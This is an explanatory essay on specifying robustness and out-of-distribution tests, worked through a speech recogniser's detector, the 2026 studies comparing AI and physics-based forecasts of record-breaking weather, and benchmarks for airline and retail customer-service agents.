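A taxi firm in Munich might prefer to pass Austrian callers to a person. The firm then has to test how well a detector recognises them. Suppose 2 per cent of calls are Austrian, and the detector flags 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the rest. Of 10,000 calls, it flags 190 of the 200 Austrian ones and 490 of the 9,800 others, so only 28 per cent of its flags are right. If 20 per cent of calls were Austrian, 83 per cent of the same detector's flags would be right. The firm therefore needs to know both flag rates and its share of Austrian callers to work out how many staff it needs.

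It should also check whether the handover prevents many mistakes. The recogniser gets 13 per cent of Austrian orders and 8 per cent of the others wrong. If staff make no mistakes, handing over the 190 Austrian calls prevents about 25 wrong orders and handing over the 490 others prevents about 39, which makes 64 in total. Picking 680 calls at random would have prevented about 55. The detector is nearly useless here because the recogniser gets most Austrian orders right. If there were 200 Turkish calls instead of the Austrian ones, and the recogniser got them all wrong, the same detection rates would prevent about 229 wrong orders, against 67 for a random choice.

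In their review of detection methods, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, and that a system can also fail on inputs inside its domain because it never learned them properly. They criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since the 1 per cent of cases that a 99 per cent accurate detector gets wrong could cause serious harm. A request for "a robust detector" gives developers no specific target. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing the requirement as a pair of numbers, such as "flag at least 95 per cent of Turkish calls while flagging at most 5 per cent of calls inside the domain".

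Both numbers depend on where the company sets the detector's cut-off. A stricter cut-off flags more calls of every kind. Researchers often summarise performance across all cut-offs in one figure, the AUROC, which is the chance that the detector gives a random outside input a higher suspicion score than a random inside one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The AUROC is useful for comparing detectors, but the company has to run its detector at one cut-off, so it needs the rates at that cut-off.

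The more serious doubt is whether common detectors measure the right thing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines detectors built from a model trained only on inputs from its domain. Some measure the model's uncertainty about which label to choose, but this can be high for an ordinary input, such as a photograph of two objects, and low for a strange one. Others measure how far the model's internal representation of an input is from those of the training inputs, but a model learns only the features it needs for its task. One model trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart represented dogs so much like cats that a distance-based detector had an AUROC of 53.7 per cent.

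The paper also tested uncertainty-based detectors on 14 image models, with the cut-off set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images. On average, the detectors missed over 60 per cent of the outside images. At that rate, the Munich firm's detector would flag fewer than 80 of the 200 Austrian calls, and at most 14 per cent of its flags would be correct. The results for text were worse. A language model that judged how two sentences relate was 96.3 per cent accurate on familiar data, but the detectors missed more than nine in ten examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets poses the same task, so missing its examples would do no harm when the model still answers correctly.

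Several popular remedies helped only partly:

- Developers can train the model to be unsure about examples of outside data. This improved detection on most of the tests with new kinds of object, but lowered accuracy by over 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered pictures.
- They can add a category for "anything else". A model that learned this category from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters and mice.
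- They can use a larger model trained on more data. This helps, but slowly. Even with the largest model tested, the paper estimates that any detector using the model's representation would fall more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult images.

Even supporters of detection, such as Hodge and colleagues, list inputs close to the domain as an open challenge. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that being outside the domain is a matter of degree. They sorted images into eight levels by how much their content differed from the training data. For most detectors, the AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the lowest level to the highest. The speech company should therefore report separate detection rates for Viennese newsreaders, broad Tyrolean dialect and Turkish.

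This criticism applies most strongly to a detector meant to catch everything outside the domain. A company that has named its alternate domain can collect recordings from it and train a separate classifier to tell Austrian from German speech, or Turkish from German, without changing the recogniser. The classifier still needs testing on new speakers, and it offers no protection against callers who speak a language it wasn't trained on, such as Polish.

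The criticism also casts doubt on the part of ISO's draft that treats low uncertainty as a sign of robustness. The draft describes measuring how spread out a model's predicted probabilities are, or how much its predictions vary when parts of the network are switched off at random. A recogniser that confidently turned every Turkish call into the same German address would do very well on both measures.

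### Justifying a threshold in advance

ISO's draft contains no numerical thresholds. Under it, the organisation should set its own, based on the task, the domain, the use case and existing knowledge, and document the reasons. It should do this at the start of the project or, failing that, during development, guided by a baseline evaluation. Developers who have a baseline may be tempted to pick whatever figure their system already achieves, so the threshold should be based mainly on what users can tolerate.

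The threshold can be based on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a wrong order costs a taxi firm €10 and having a person take the call costs €1.40. If the person makes no mistakes and the recogniser costs almost nothing to run, the recogniser is worth using for Austrian callers as long as it gets fewer than 14 per cent of their orders wrong. The error rate for German callers is 8 per cent, which gives the threshold of 6 points. Stating the two costs lets anyone who disagrees with the threshold dispute a specific figure.

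The example also shows that a threshold on the performance drop can reject an improved system. Suppose the next version of the recogniser has error rates of 5 per cent for Germans and 12 per cent for Austrians. Both groups get better service, but the drop has grown to 7 points, so the recogniser now fails. A recogniser that got every order wrong in both countries would have a drop of zero and pass. The company should therefore also set a limit on the Austrian error rate, here 14 per cent, and give that limit priority when deciding whether to serve Austrians.

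For safety, the company has to derive the model's threshold from the failure rate it can accept for the whole system. Suppose the maker of a voice-controlled wheelchair can accept one collision for every 10,000 times the user says "stop". If a bumper sensor prevents nine in ten collisions after a missed command, the recogniser can miss at most one command in 1,000. By the rule of three, the maker needs 3,000 trials without a miss to support that rate. But the sensor and the recogniser may fail together, for instance in a crowd, where voices drown out the command and people's legs interfere with the sensor. If the sensor prevents only half the collisions there, the recogniser can miss at most one command in 5,000, and the maker needs 15,000 such trials in crowds. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, also describes getting from a model's robustness to claims about a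 whole system as a challenge.

The test must also be able to check the threshold. With a margin of error of 2.4 points, a test can show that a drop is below 1 point only if the measured drop is negative. The company should run a small pilot to estimate the error rates and how similar results from the same speaker are, use those estimates to calculate the sample size, and then run the final test on new speakers.

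The specification should also fix the number of tests. Under ISO's rule, a recogniser with a true drop of 7 points has about a 22 per cent chance of passing a single test against the 6-point threshold. If the company runs the test three times on new recordings and reports the best result, the chance rises to about half. An assessor should ask how many tests the company ran and see all the results.

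ISO's draft requires regular checks on fresh data against the same thresholds once the product is in use, with more frequent checks where the risk is higher. If the company relaxes a threshold at that stage, it should say so and give a reason that would have been just as good before it saw the result.

### From specification to claim

The table sets out what each specification needs and which claim a good result can support. The figures are illustrative.

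| Specification | Data | Method | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named domain: Austrian German | Two-set data with correct orders | Performance drop with its interval | "For Austrians like those we sampled, 2.6 to 7.4 points more orders go wrong." |
| Several named domains: Austrian and Swiss German | One set for each, recorded in the same way | A separate drop for each | "Both drops are below 6 points." |
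| A criterion: speech under 5 dB | Paired data | Targeted test, or drop on paired data | "Adding this noise makes 8 to 12 points more orders go wrong." |
| A range of perturbations with stated frequencies | A common dataset and an input model | Estimated probability of failure | "With noise drawn from this model, fewer than 1 per cent of orders go wrong." |
| Known kinds of input in other proportions | A common dataset with attributes recorded | Worst shift within stated limits | "At least 90 per cent of orders are right for any mix within these limits." |
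| Named inputs to hand over: Turkish calls | Two-set data marked "inside" or "outside" | OOD detection at a fixed cut-off | "The detector flags 95 per cent of Turkish calls and 5 per cent of calls inside the domain." |
| Everything outside the domain | Examples only, since no sample can be representative | OOD detection, reported for each kind of example | "The detector flags these kinds of input at these rates." |

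## How the criterion changed the verdict on record-breaking weather

In April 2026 a team of statisticians and climate scientists reported that AI weather models do worse than a physics-based model on record-breaking weather. In October two other teams reported the opposite for record heat. Much of the disagreement comes from which days each team scored, what kind of forecast it compared and which data it treated as the truth.

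### The test that favoured physics

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), calculates the weather from physics equations. The AI models learned from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather also used for training in the cyclone experiment.

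The criterion was a local record. For each grid cell $s$ and calendar month $m$, the heat record is

$r_{s,m} = \max_{t \in m} x_{s,t}$

where $x_{s,t}$ is the temperature at time $t$, and $t$ runs over that month in every year from 1979 to 2017. Any higher temperature in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counts as a record-breaking event. Cold and wind records work in the same way. Two people who apply this rule to the same data will pick the same events. On land outside Antarctica, it selected 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. These are far from independent, because one heatwave can break the record in hundreds of neighbouring cells.

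Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks). The gap was widest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated the intensity of extremes, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. Zhang and colleagues inferred that the forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The pattern was the same in 2018.

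In the main comparison, the researchers checked the AI forecasts against ERA5 but checked HRES against ECMWF's *operational analysis*, its estimate of the weather at the moment an HRES forecast starts. They then checked all the forecasts against the operational analysis, using versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted to daily forecasting, and HRES still performed best. That version of GraphCast had trained on operational data from 2016 to 2021, which should have helped it because the period includes both test years.

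In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

### Why a perfect forecast can look too mild

The main objection is that Zhang and colleagues chose the days to score by what happened on them. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by

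$Y = S + N$

degrees, where forecasters can work out $S$ from today's weather but cannot predict $N$. The two parts are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast of the average outcome is $S$, because $N$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

Now take only the days that turned out 3 degrees warmer than normal. Some had a high $S$, some a high $N$, and most had a bit of both. Since the parts vary equally, each supplies half of the 3 degrees on average:

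$E[S \mid Y = 3] = \dfrac{1}{1+1} \times 3 = 1.5$

The perfect forecast is therefore 1.5 degrees too low on those days. On days that turned out 4 degrees warmer, it is 2 degrees too low. The shortfall grows with the outcome, much as it did for the AI models, although nothing caps this forecast. Yet on days when the forecast was 1.5 degrees, the outcomes averaged 1.5 degrees.

Scoring only the extreme days can also reward exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. A forecaster who doubles every forecast, to $2S$, will be right on average on the 3-degree days. The typical (root mean square) error on those days is 1.4 degrees, against 1.7 for the perfect forecast. Over all days, the exaggerated forecast is worse, with an error of 1.4 degrees against 1.0.

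The example applies to the AI models because of how their developers trained them. GraphCast learned to minimise squared error, which teaches a model to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Pangu-Weather and FuXi learned to minimise absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. In the example, the average and the median are both $S$. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) both make this argument about squared error. HRES instead simulates one possible future. In the example, that is $S$ plus a fresh random draw, which exceeds 3 degrees as often as the real weather does, on 1.7 per cent of days. A perfect forecast of the average, $S$,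 exceeds 3 degrees on only 0.13 per cent of days, about a thirteenth as often, so the low number of records in the AI forecasts is weak evidence that the models can't extrapolate.

Selecting days by outcome explains why the AI forecasts were too mild on records, but not why they were milder than HRES. The fresh draw is independent of the real $N$, so an ideal single simulation would also average 1.5 on the 3-degree days. HRES's stronger forecasts must have come from more information about those days, a tendency to exaggerate extremes, or a favorable choice of reference data.

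Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and added checks. In one, they kept only the cases where HRES and the operational GraphCast had both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES again had smaller errors. This check avoids selecting cases by outcome, but leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast. They also varied how high a forecast had to be to count as predicting a record, which makes the comparison fairer to models with muted forecasts. HRES still separated records from other cases better than the AI models did, with each system judged against its own reference data.

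### Scoring every day

A *threshold-weighted score* can focus on extremes without selecting days by their outcome. It applies to forecasts that give probabilities. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most $z$, $x$ is the actual temperature and $u$ is the old record, the score is

$\displaystyle\int_u^\infty \left(F(z) - \mathbb{1}[x \le z]\right)^2 dz$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the temperature was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The integral starts at the record, so differences between forecasts at ordinary temperatures don't count. But every day gets a score, including days without a record, when any probability placed above $u$ adds a penalty.

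Suppose the record is 40 °C, and a weather pattern brings 42 °C on 20 per cent of days and less than 40 °C on the rest. One forecaster correctly puts the chance of breaking the record at 20 per cent, and another puts it at 60 per cent.

| Forecast chance of 42 °C | Score on record days | Score on other days | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 60% (exaggerated) | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

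The exaggerated forecast scores better on the record days alone. Over all days, it scores twice as badly as the correct forecast of 20 per cent, which no other probability would beat. Scoring over all days works only if testers set the threshold from past data, before they know the outcomes.

### Forecasts with a range of outcomes

To use such a score, testers need forecasts that give probabilities. ECMWF produces them by running its physics-based model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, a set of runs called an ensemble. If 10 of the 50 runs exceed the record, the forecast chance of breaking the record is 20 per cent. Several newer AI systems also produce ensembles.

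Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over land in 2022, using monthly records from 1979 to 2021 as thresholds and ERA5 as the reference. They also raised the thresholds beyond the records, in steps scaled to how much each place's monthly extremes vary from year to year. The table compares the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores with those of ECMWF's ensemble.

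| | At the record, 2 days ahead | At the record, 10 days ahead | 2 standard deviations beyond it, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18 to 34% better | 2 to 10% better | 26 to 46% better |
| Cold | 34 to 41% better | 9 to 17% better | Three better, U-Cast 4% worse |
| Wind | Three 16 to 19% better, GenCast-mini 29% worse | Three better, GenCast-mini worse | ArchesWeatherGen better, the other three worse |

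GenCast-mini is a smaller version of another system, so its poor wind results may not apply to the full one. The heat results in the last column are based on only the 28 combinations of grid cell and time that were that far beyond the record, and some of these probably belong to the same heatwave.

The AI ensembles' advantage on heat also came largely from days without a record. For WeatherNext 2, one of the stronger systems, these days accounted for about 99 per cent of the improvement at the record threshold two days ahead. Avoiding false alarms is useful because people stop heeding warnings that keep failing, but it is a different skill from predicting a heatwave. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, which made the ensemble easy to beat. The cold results are better evidence of skill on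 the events themselves. At the same margin beyond the record, all four AI ensembles scored better than the physics-based ensemble on the cold extremes that occurred, and WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half as large.

Wessel and colleagues also studied 2022, but only heat, at lead times from 12 hours to 5 days. They tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast on a finer grid, with records from 1979 to 2017 and the operational analysis as the reference. They judged forecasts of records mainly by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if a record occurred, 0 if not). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble, and GenCast 21 per cent better. For a lower threshold, which only 1 per cent of past temperatures had exceeded, the AI systems' advantage fell from about 30 per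 cent at 12 hours to between 14 and 18 per cent at 5 days.

Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the heat records were hotter than any of the physics-based ensemble's 50 runs predicted, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI ensembles. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every physics-based run predicted, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

Weather services usually correct such forecasts statistically before publishing them. When Wessel and colleagues applied a common correction, the physics-based ensemble missed only 9 to 16 per cent of records, so a comparison of missed records alone would have shown little difference between it and the AI systems. But the ensemble now predicted records about 40 per cent too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent.

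Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES was hotter than the average of the physics-based ensemble on more than 80 per cent of records. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, which doesn't smooth out extremes as an average does. That can't be the full explanation, because a run picked at random from the ensemble would be hotter than the average only about half the time. HRES may have gained from its finer grid, which the operational analysis shares.

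### Correcting the original models

Each of the three AI models in the first test produces a single forecast, but it may still contain useful information about extremes. In the earlier example, someone who knows that a forecast of 1.5 degrees often precedes much hotter days can issue a warning even though 1.5 is unremarkable.

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) measured this information for the same three models and HRES, using forecasts for 2020. For each model, place and lead time, they matched forecasts with outcomes and estimated a range of probable outcomes for each forecast value, requiring only that higher forecasts correspond to higher outcomes. They then scored these ranges against ERA5 using a threshold-weighted score. On monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for temperature, wind, air pressure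 and rainfall at every lead time from one to ten days.

This shows how good the corrected forecasts could be, because the researchers fitted the correction to the same outcomes they used to score the forecasts. A weather service would have to fit it to data from earlier years. The method only assigns probability to outcomes in the data it was fitted to, so if those data also define the record, it would give every new record a probability of zero. GraphCast's forecasts may well contain more information about records than HRES's, but a forecaster would need another method to use it.

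### When the reference data decide the winner

ERA5 and the operational analysis both combine observations with a weather model, so neither is a direct measurement. ERA5 uses an older model on a coarser grid. Van Velthoven and colleagues returned to the single forecasts for 2020 and changed only the reference. The table gives typical errors two days ahead for events that were records in ERA5.

| | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against operational analysis |
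|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES is the worst model when scored against ERA5 and the best when scored against the operational analysis, although the forecasts and events are the same. Each system does well against the data it starts from. HRES has the smallest wind errors against both datasets, so the original finding holds up better for wind. These figures come from a coarser grid and slightly different records, so they don't exactly repeat the first test.

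Which events were records also depends on the dataset. In this comparison, ERA5 contained 7,754 heat records and the operational analysis 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both.

The choice of reference dataset also affects the results for ensembles. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble predicted records better than the AI systems three days ahead, but worse at three and a half days. They therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were 7 to 10 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days and 16 to 19 per cent better at three and a half. This is the most persuasive evidence for the AI systems on heat, because none of them trained directly on the station data, though both reference datasets draw on station readings. But about half of the station records were hotter than every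 run in the AI ensembles.

### Local records and global records

All of these tests use local records, but an event can be new to one place and familiar elsewhere. Britain first reached 40 °C in July 2022, a temperature that is ordinary for southern Spain. The records are also monthly, so a warm January day can break one at a temperature the same town often reaches in April. If a model was trained on data from the whole world, that data may include many similar situations.

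The rain that hit Dubai in April 2024 was also unprecedented only locally, since similar storms had already brought as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of published studies, reports that both GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast the Dubai rain up to eight days ahead. By contrast, the model whose training data contained no strong tropical cyclones from anywhere in the tropics failed to predict them.

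A local record is the right criterion for a city whose drains or hospitals can cope only with past weather, but it is a poor test of whether a model can extrapolate beyond its training data. That test would need events with no close counterpart in the training data from any place or season, judged by the combination of conditions as well as by a single variable. Such events are rare, so the test would have far fewer cases than the 162,751 heat records of 2020.

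### What remains disputed

Messori and colleagues still found in November 2026 that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. Their review covered 73 journal articles, only a handful of which dealt with records, and left out preprints such as the October studies. Almost all the tests of records they reviewed used AI models that produce a single forecast, so their conclusion is weak evidence about AI ensembles. Zhang and colleagues said in May that they were evaluating ensembles.

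For heat, the evidence now favours the AI ensembles up to five days ahead, though both studies cover only 2022. The evidence on wind is less clear. HRES had the smallest errors on observed wind records, but the AI models did better against ERA5 when both they and HRES had forecast a record. Chalumeau and colleagues also found that peak winds were too weak in AI forecasts of tropical cyclones, although the AI system behind WeatherNext 2 predicted storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. Neither October study tested rainfall.

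The researchers also disagree about the cause of the original result. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to a structural failure to extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the evidence doesn't establish such a failure, and Wessel and colleagues accept that such a limit may exist without making the AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one on record heat.

Biegert and colleagues summarise a joint test that Biegert, Allen and Lerch have since worked on with Zhang, using 2022 forecasts from HRES and three AI models with the same starting data and reference. HRES performed best when the researchers scored only observed records. When they used corrected forecasts and a threshold-weighted score, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models mostly erred by missing records, and HRES by raising false alarms. The researchers attribute the changes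 in ranking mainly to systematically high or low forecasts, rather than to differences in how well the models distinguished record days from other days. Nobody has yet shown how much of that error a weather service could correct before the next record occurs.

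## Specifying tests for language models and agents

The weather researchers knew which years of data the AI models were trained on, so they could tell which temperatures were new to the models. Testers can rarely do this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the training data are vast and developers disclose little about them. Developers also seldom name a narrow intended domain, because they sell one model for translation, programming, customer service and much else.

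Training in stages adds to the difficulty. A model usually learns first from a large body of text (pretraining), then from examples of instructions with good responses, and then from rounds that reward preferred behaviour. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that an input can be familiar from one stage and new to another. For example, a programming request in an unusual format may resemble plenty of pretraining text but none of the instruction examples. A model that gets it wrong may well be able to write the program and have failed only to follow the request. If so, more code in the training data wouldn't help. A claim that an input is out-of-distribution for a model should therefore specify the stage. It should also state whether testers have a representative sample of that stage's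 data, an unrepresentative part or summary of it, or none of it.

### Defining "outside" without the training data

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can still define "outside" by the product's intended domain, which consists of the people who will use the product, the tools the model can operate and the instructions the company gives it. An airline can describe these as precisely as a carmaker describes an operational design domain, even if it knows nothing about the model's training. But the model's training data may cover domains outside the product's, as the recogniser's training data included Austrian newsreaders.

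Testers who want inputs that the model cannot have seen can use material created after its training ended. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on two Claude models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the test used, so neither could have read about it in pretraining. However, the material must be newer than every stage of training, including those after pretraining. Anthropic later trained the released version of one of these models, Haiku 4.5, on invented scenarios like those in the test. New material may also resemble what the model has already seen, as a report of yesterday's football match resembles thousands of earlier ones.

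Another option is to write new tasks and keep them private. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition for industrial maintenance agents. The organisers gave teams 11 public tasks and held back 11 more about types of equipment that the public tasks didn't cover. Private tasks lose their value once they leak, so testers need to keep writing new ones.

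Testers can also hold out a whole family of tasks. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose ranking agents on five of a benchmark's six families and checking whether the ranking holds on the sixth, repeating this until each family has been held out once. An airline could refine its agent's instructions using booking-change tasks and save refund tasks for the final test. Refund tasks would then play no part in the airline's development work, but the underlying model's training data may include thousands of them.

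Only researchers who train a model themselves can know exactly what it has seen. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on letter puzzles to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The puzzles used two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. When tested on combinations of operations they had seen in training, the models got every step and answer right. The researchers then trained on three of the four possible pairs and tested on the fourth, which applies the second operation twice. The written steps were still right every time, but only 0.01 per cent of the final answers were.

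This design makes clear what counts as outside the training data, but it has little bearing on how well current models reason. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and were trained only on letter puzzles. The largest ready-made model in the study had 14 billion parameters. Current models have learned from far more varied material and can often run a program to check their answers. Even in the study, the model adapted quickly when examples of the new kind made up only about 0.015 per cent of the training data.

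### An airline's customer-service agent

Suppose an airline builds an *agent*, a language model that carries out tasks in several steps by using software tools. It can look up bookings, change them and pay refunds under the airline's written policy. The intended domain is text conversations with the airline's customers about bookings and refunds. Performance is the share of conversations that leave the records in the state the policy requires.

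An existing benchmark, τ-bench, and its successor, τ²-bench, fit this example. They simulate the service desks of an airline and a retailer, with a second language model playing the customer. In the original version, according to *CAST* (2026), the airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools, 6 of which change records. The retailer has 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, 7 of which change records. The retailer's desk is a convenient alternate domain because the conversations take the same form while the policy, tools and records differ. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) adds that retail agents deal with stock and exchanges across several orders, while airline agents deal with multi-part journeys, baggage and travel certificates.

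The retail test is worth running if the airline plans to open an online shop, or if the supplier wants to sell the agent to retailers. An airline that will only sell flights learns little from the test.

Apart from the policy and tools that each desk supplies, the agent has to stay the same in both domains. If engineers also rewrite its general instructions for the retailer, they are testing a different system. Even a small rewrite can affect scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran the same agent on visual puzzle games, mazes and command-line tasks, then changed a single instruction to encourage it to stop and report difficulties. Average scores rose by 1.4 to 7.3 percentage points on the games and in seven of eight comparisons on the mazes. On the command-line tasks they changed little, and in no consistent direction. The altered agent also cost more to run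 on the games and mazes, so some of the gain may have come from extra computation.

τ²-bench has 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. If the agent completes 42 of the first and 80 of the second, the performance drop is 14 points, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 27. The airline could run every task ten times, but that wouldn't add any new kinds of request.

Repeated runs are still useful for another reason. An agent that completes every task half the time and an agent that always completes the same half of the tasks both score 50 per cent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate the two with a measure of consistency,

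$C = \dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the success rate on task $t$. The first agent scores 0 and the second scores 1. The airline can manage the second more easily, because it can send the tasks that always fail to a person.

### Criteria for the agent

The airline also wants to test three atypical circumstances: a failed tool call, contradictory instructions and a customer who changes the request midway. Each needs a rule that two testers would apply the same way.

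For the failed tool call, the rule could be "the agent's first attempt to change a booking returns a time-out error". Testers run each task once normally and once with the fault, which gives paired data. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate with faults by the rate without them and cap the result at 1. If success falls from 84 to 63 per cent, the ratio is 0.75. An agent that falls from 40 to 30 per cent also gets 0.75, although it succeeds much less often, so the airline should report both rates.

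The rule also has to specify whether the booking changed before the time-out. If it did, an agent that tries again might pay a refund twice. If the tool never recovers, the agent can't complete the task. It should then tell the customer or hand over to a person, and testers have to count either response as a success.

Contradictory instructions need a written rule about which one the agent should follow. If the policy forbids a refund and the customer insists on one, the agent should follow the policy. If the customer gives two different travel dates, the agent should ask which is right.

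*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder conflict, in which the customer has a genuine request but confidently suggests a wrong remedy, such as upgrading to business class. The suggestion does not change the correct outcome, so testers can compare the same task with and without it. Across τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, five models scored between 86 and 91 per cent without the suggestion and between 54 and 79 per cent with it. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest score without the suggestion, 91 per cent, but came third with it, at 67 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score with the suggestion, falling only from 89 to 79 per cent. These simulated customers had instructions to give way if the agent objected. Performance dropped further when customers demanded a detailed explanation before giving way.

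*AgentChangeBench* (2025) tests changed requests with 315 tasks in airline, retail and banking service, in which the simulated customer moves through a sequence of goals fixed in advance. The rule for the airline test could be that the customer asks for a new date, then asks for a refund instead after the agent has found the booking but before it changes anything. The right comparison is with a customer who wants the refund from the start, because both conversations should end with the same records. Comparing it with a customer who only wants a new date would mix up the effect of changing the request with the difference between refunds and date changes.

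| Specification | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's service desk | Two-set: airline and retail tasks, each with its correct final records | Performance drop with its interval |
| Failed tool call | Paired: the same task with and without the fault | Drop on paired data, with both success rates |
| Contradictory instructions | Paired: the same task with and without the conflict, plus a rule for which instruction wins | Targeted test that counts breaches of the rule |
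| Request changed midway | Paired: the same final request, made at the start or after a change | Drop on paired data |

All of these tests can use simulated customers, which are cheap but may not behave like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares simulated and human customers on 165 of τ-bench's tasks and reports how their behaviour differs. It also notes that later audits found problems in the original tasks and their scoring. The airline should therefore have people play the customer in a sample of the conversations, and check by hand the outcomes specified as correct.

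### Whether results carry over between domains

A company choosing between agents would like to know whether the best one on a benchmark will also be the best in its own business. Testers measure this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the agents in the same order and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For $n$ agents without ties, a common version is

$\rho = 1 - \dfrac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$

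where $d$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Suppose the agents ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on airline tasks come 4th, 2nd, 1st, 3rd and 5th on retail tasks. The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho$ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The airline's best agent is the retailer's second worst.

Real correlations can be almost that low. In *General agent evaluation* (2026), Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs, each with five language models, on six benchmarks, without adapting the agents to individual benchmarks. The rank correlations between benchmarks, cited in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A result on one benchmark could therefore be a fairly good or a poor guide to another, depending on the pair. According to Rodionov, the choice of language model explained more of the difference in overall scores than the agent's design did among agents built on commercial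 models.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* argues that benchmarks should rank agents by *predictive validity*, the correlation between agents' ranks on familiar and unfamiliar data, instead of by average score alone. It proposes three ways to choose the unfamiliar data:

- a random sample of held-back tasks from the same benchmark, which is the mildest test;
- a whole family of tasks that had no part in the original ranking;
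- the same tasks with reworded requests, renamed equipment, dates expressed differently or irrelevant details added.

Under the paper's criterion, a correlation of at least 0.85 on at least two of these would refute its concern. Nobody has run the full study yet. The supporting evidence comes from industrial maintenance and may not hold for customer service.

Much of that evidence comes from the maintenance competition, in which every team had to use the same language model. In the planning track, the correlation between 20 teams' ranks on the public and hidden tasks was 0.69, and the average score fell from 54 to 43 per cent. In the execution track, the correlation for 13 teams was −0.13, and the average fell only from 55 to 53 per cent. With so few teams, the second correlation is very uncertain (95 per cent interval about −0.64 to 0.45). The scores were also coarse. One leading team fell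 from 73 to 45 per cent by completing 5 of 11 tasks instead of 8.

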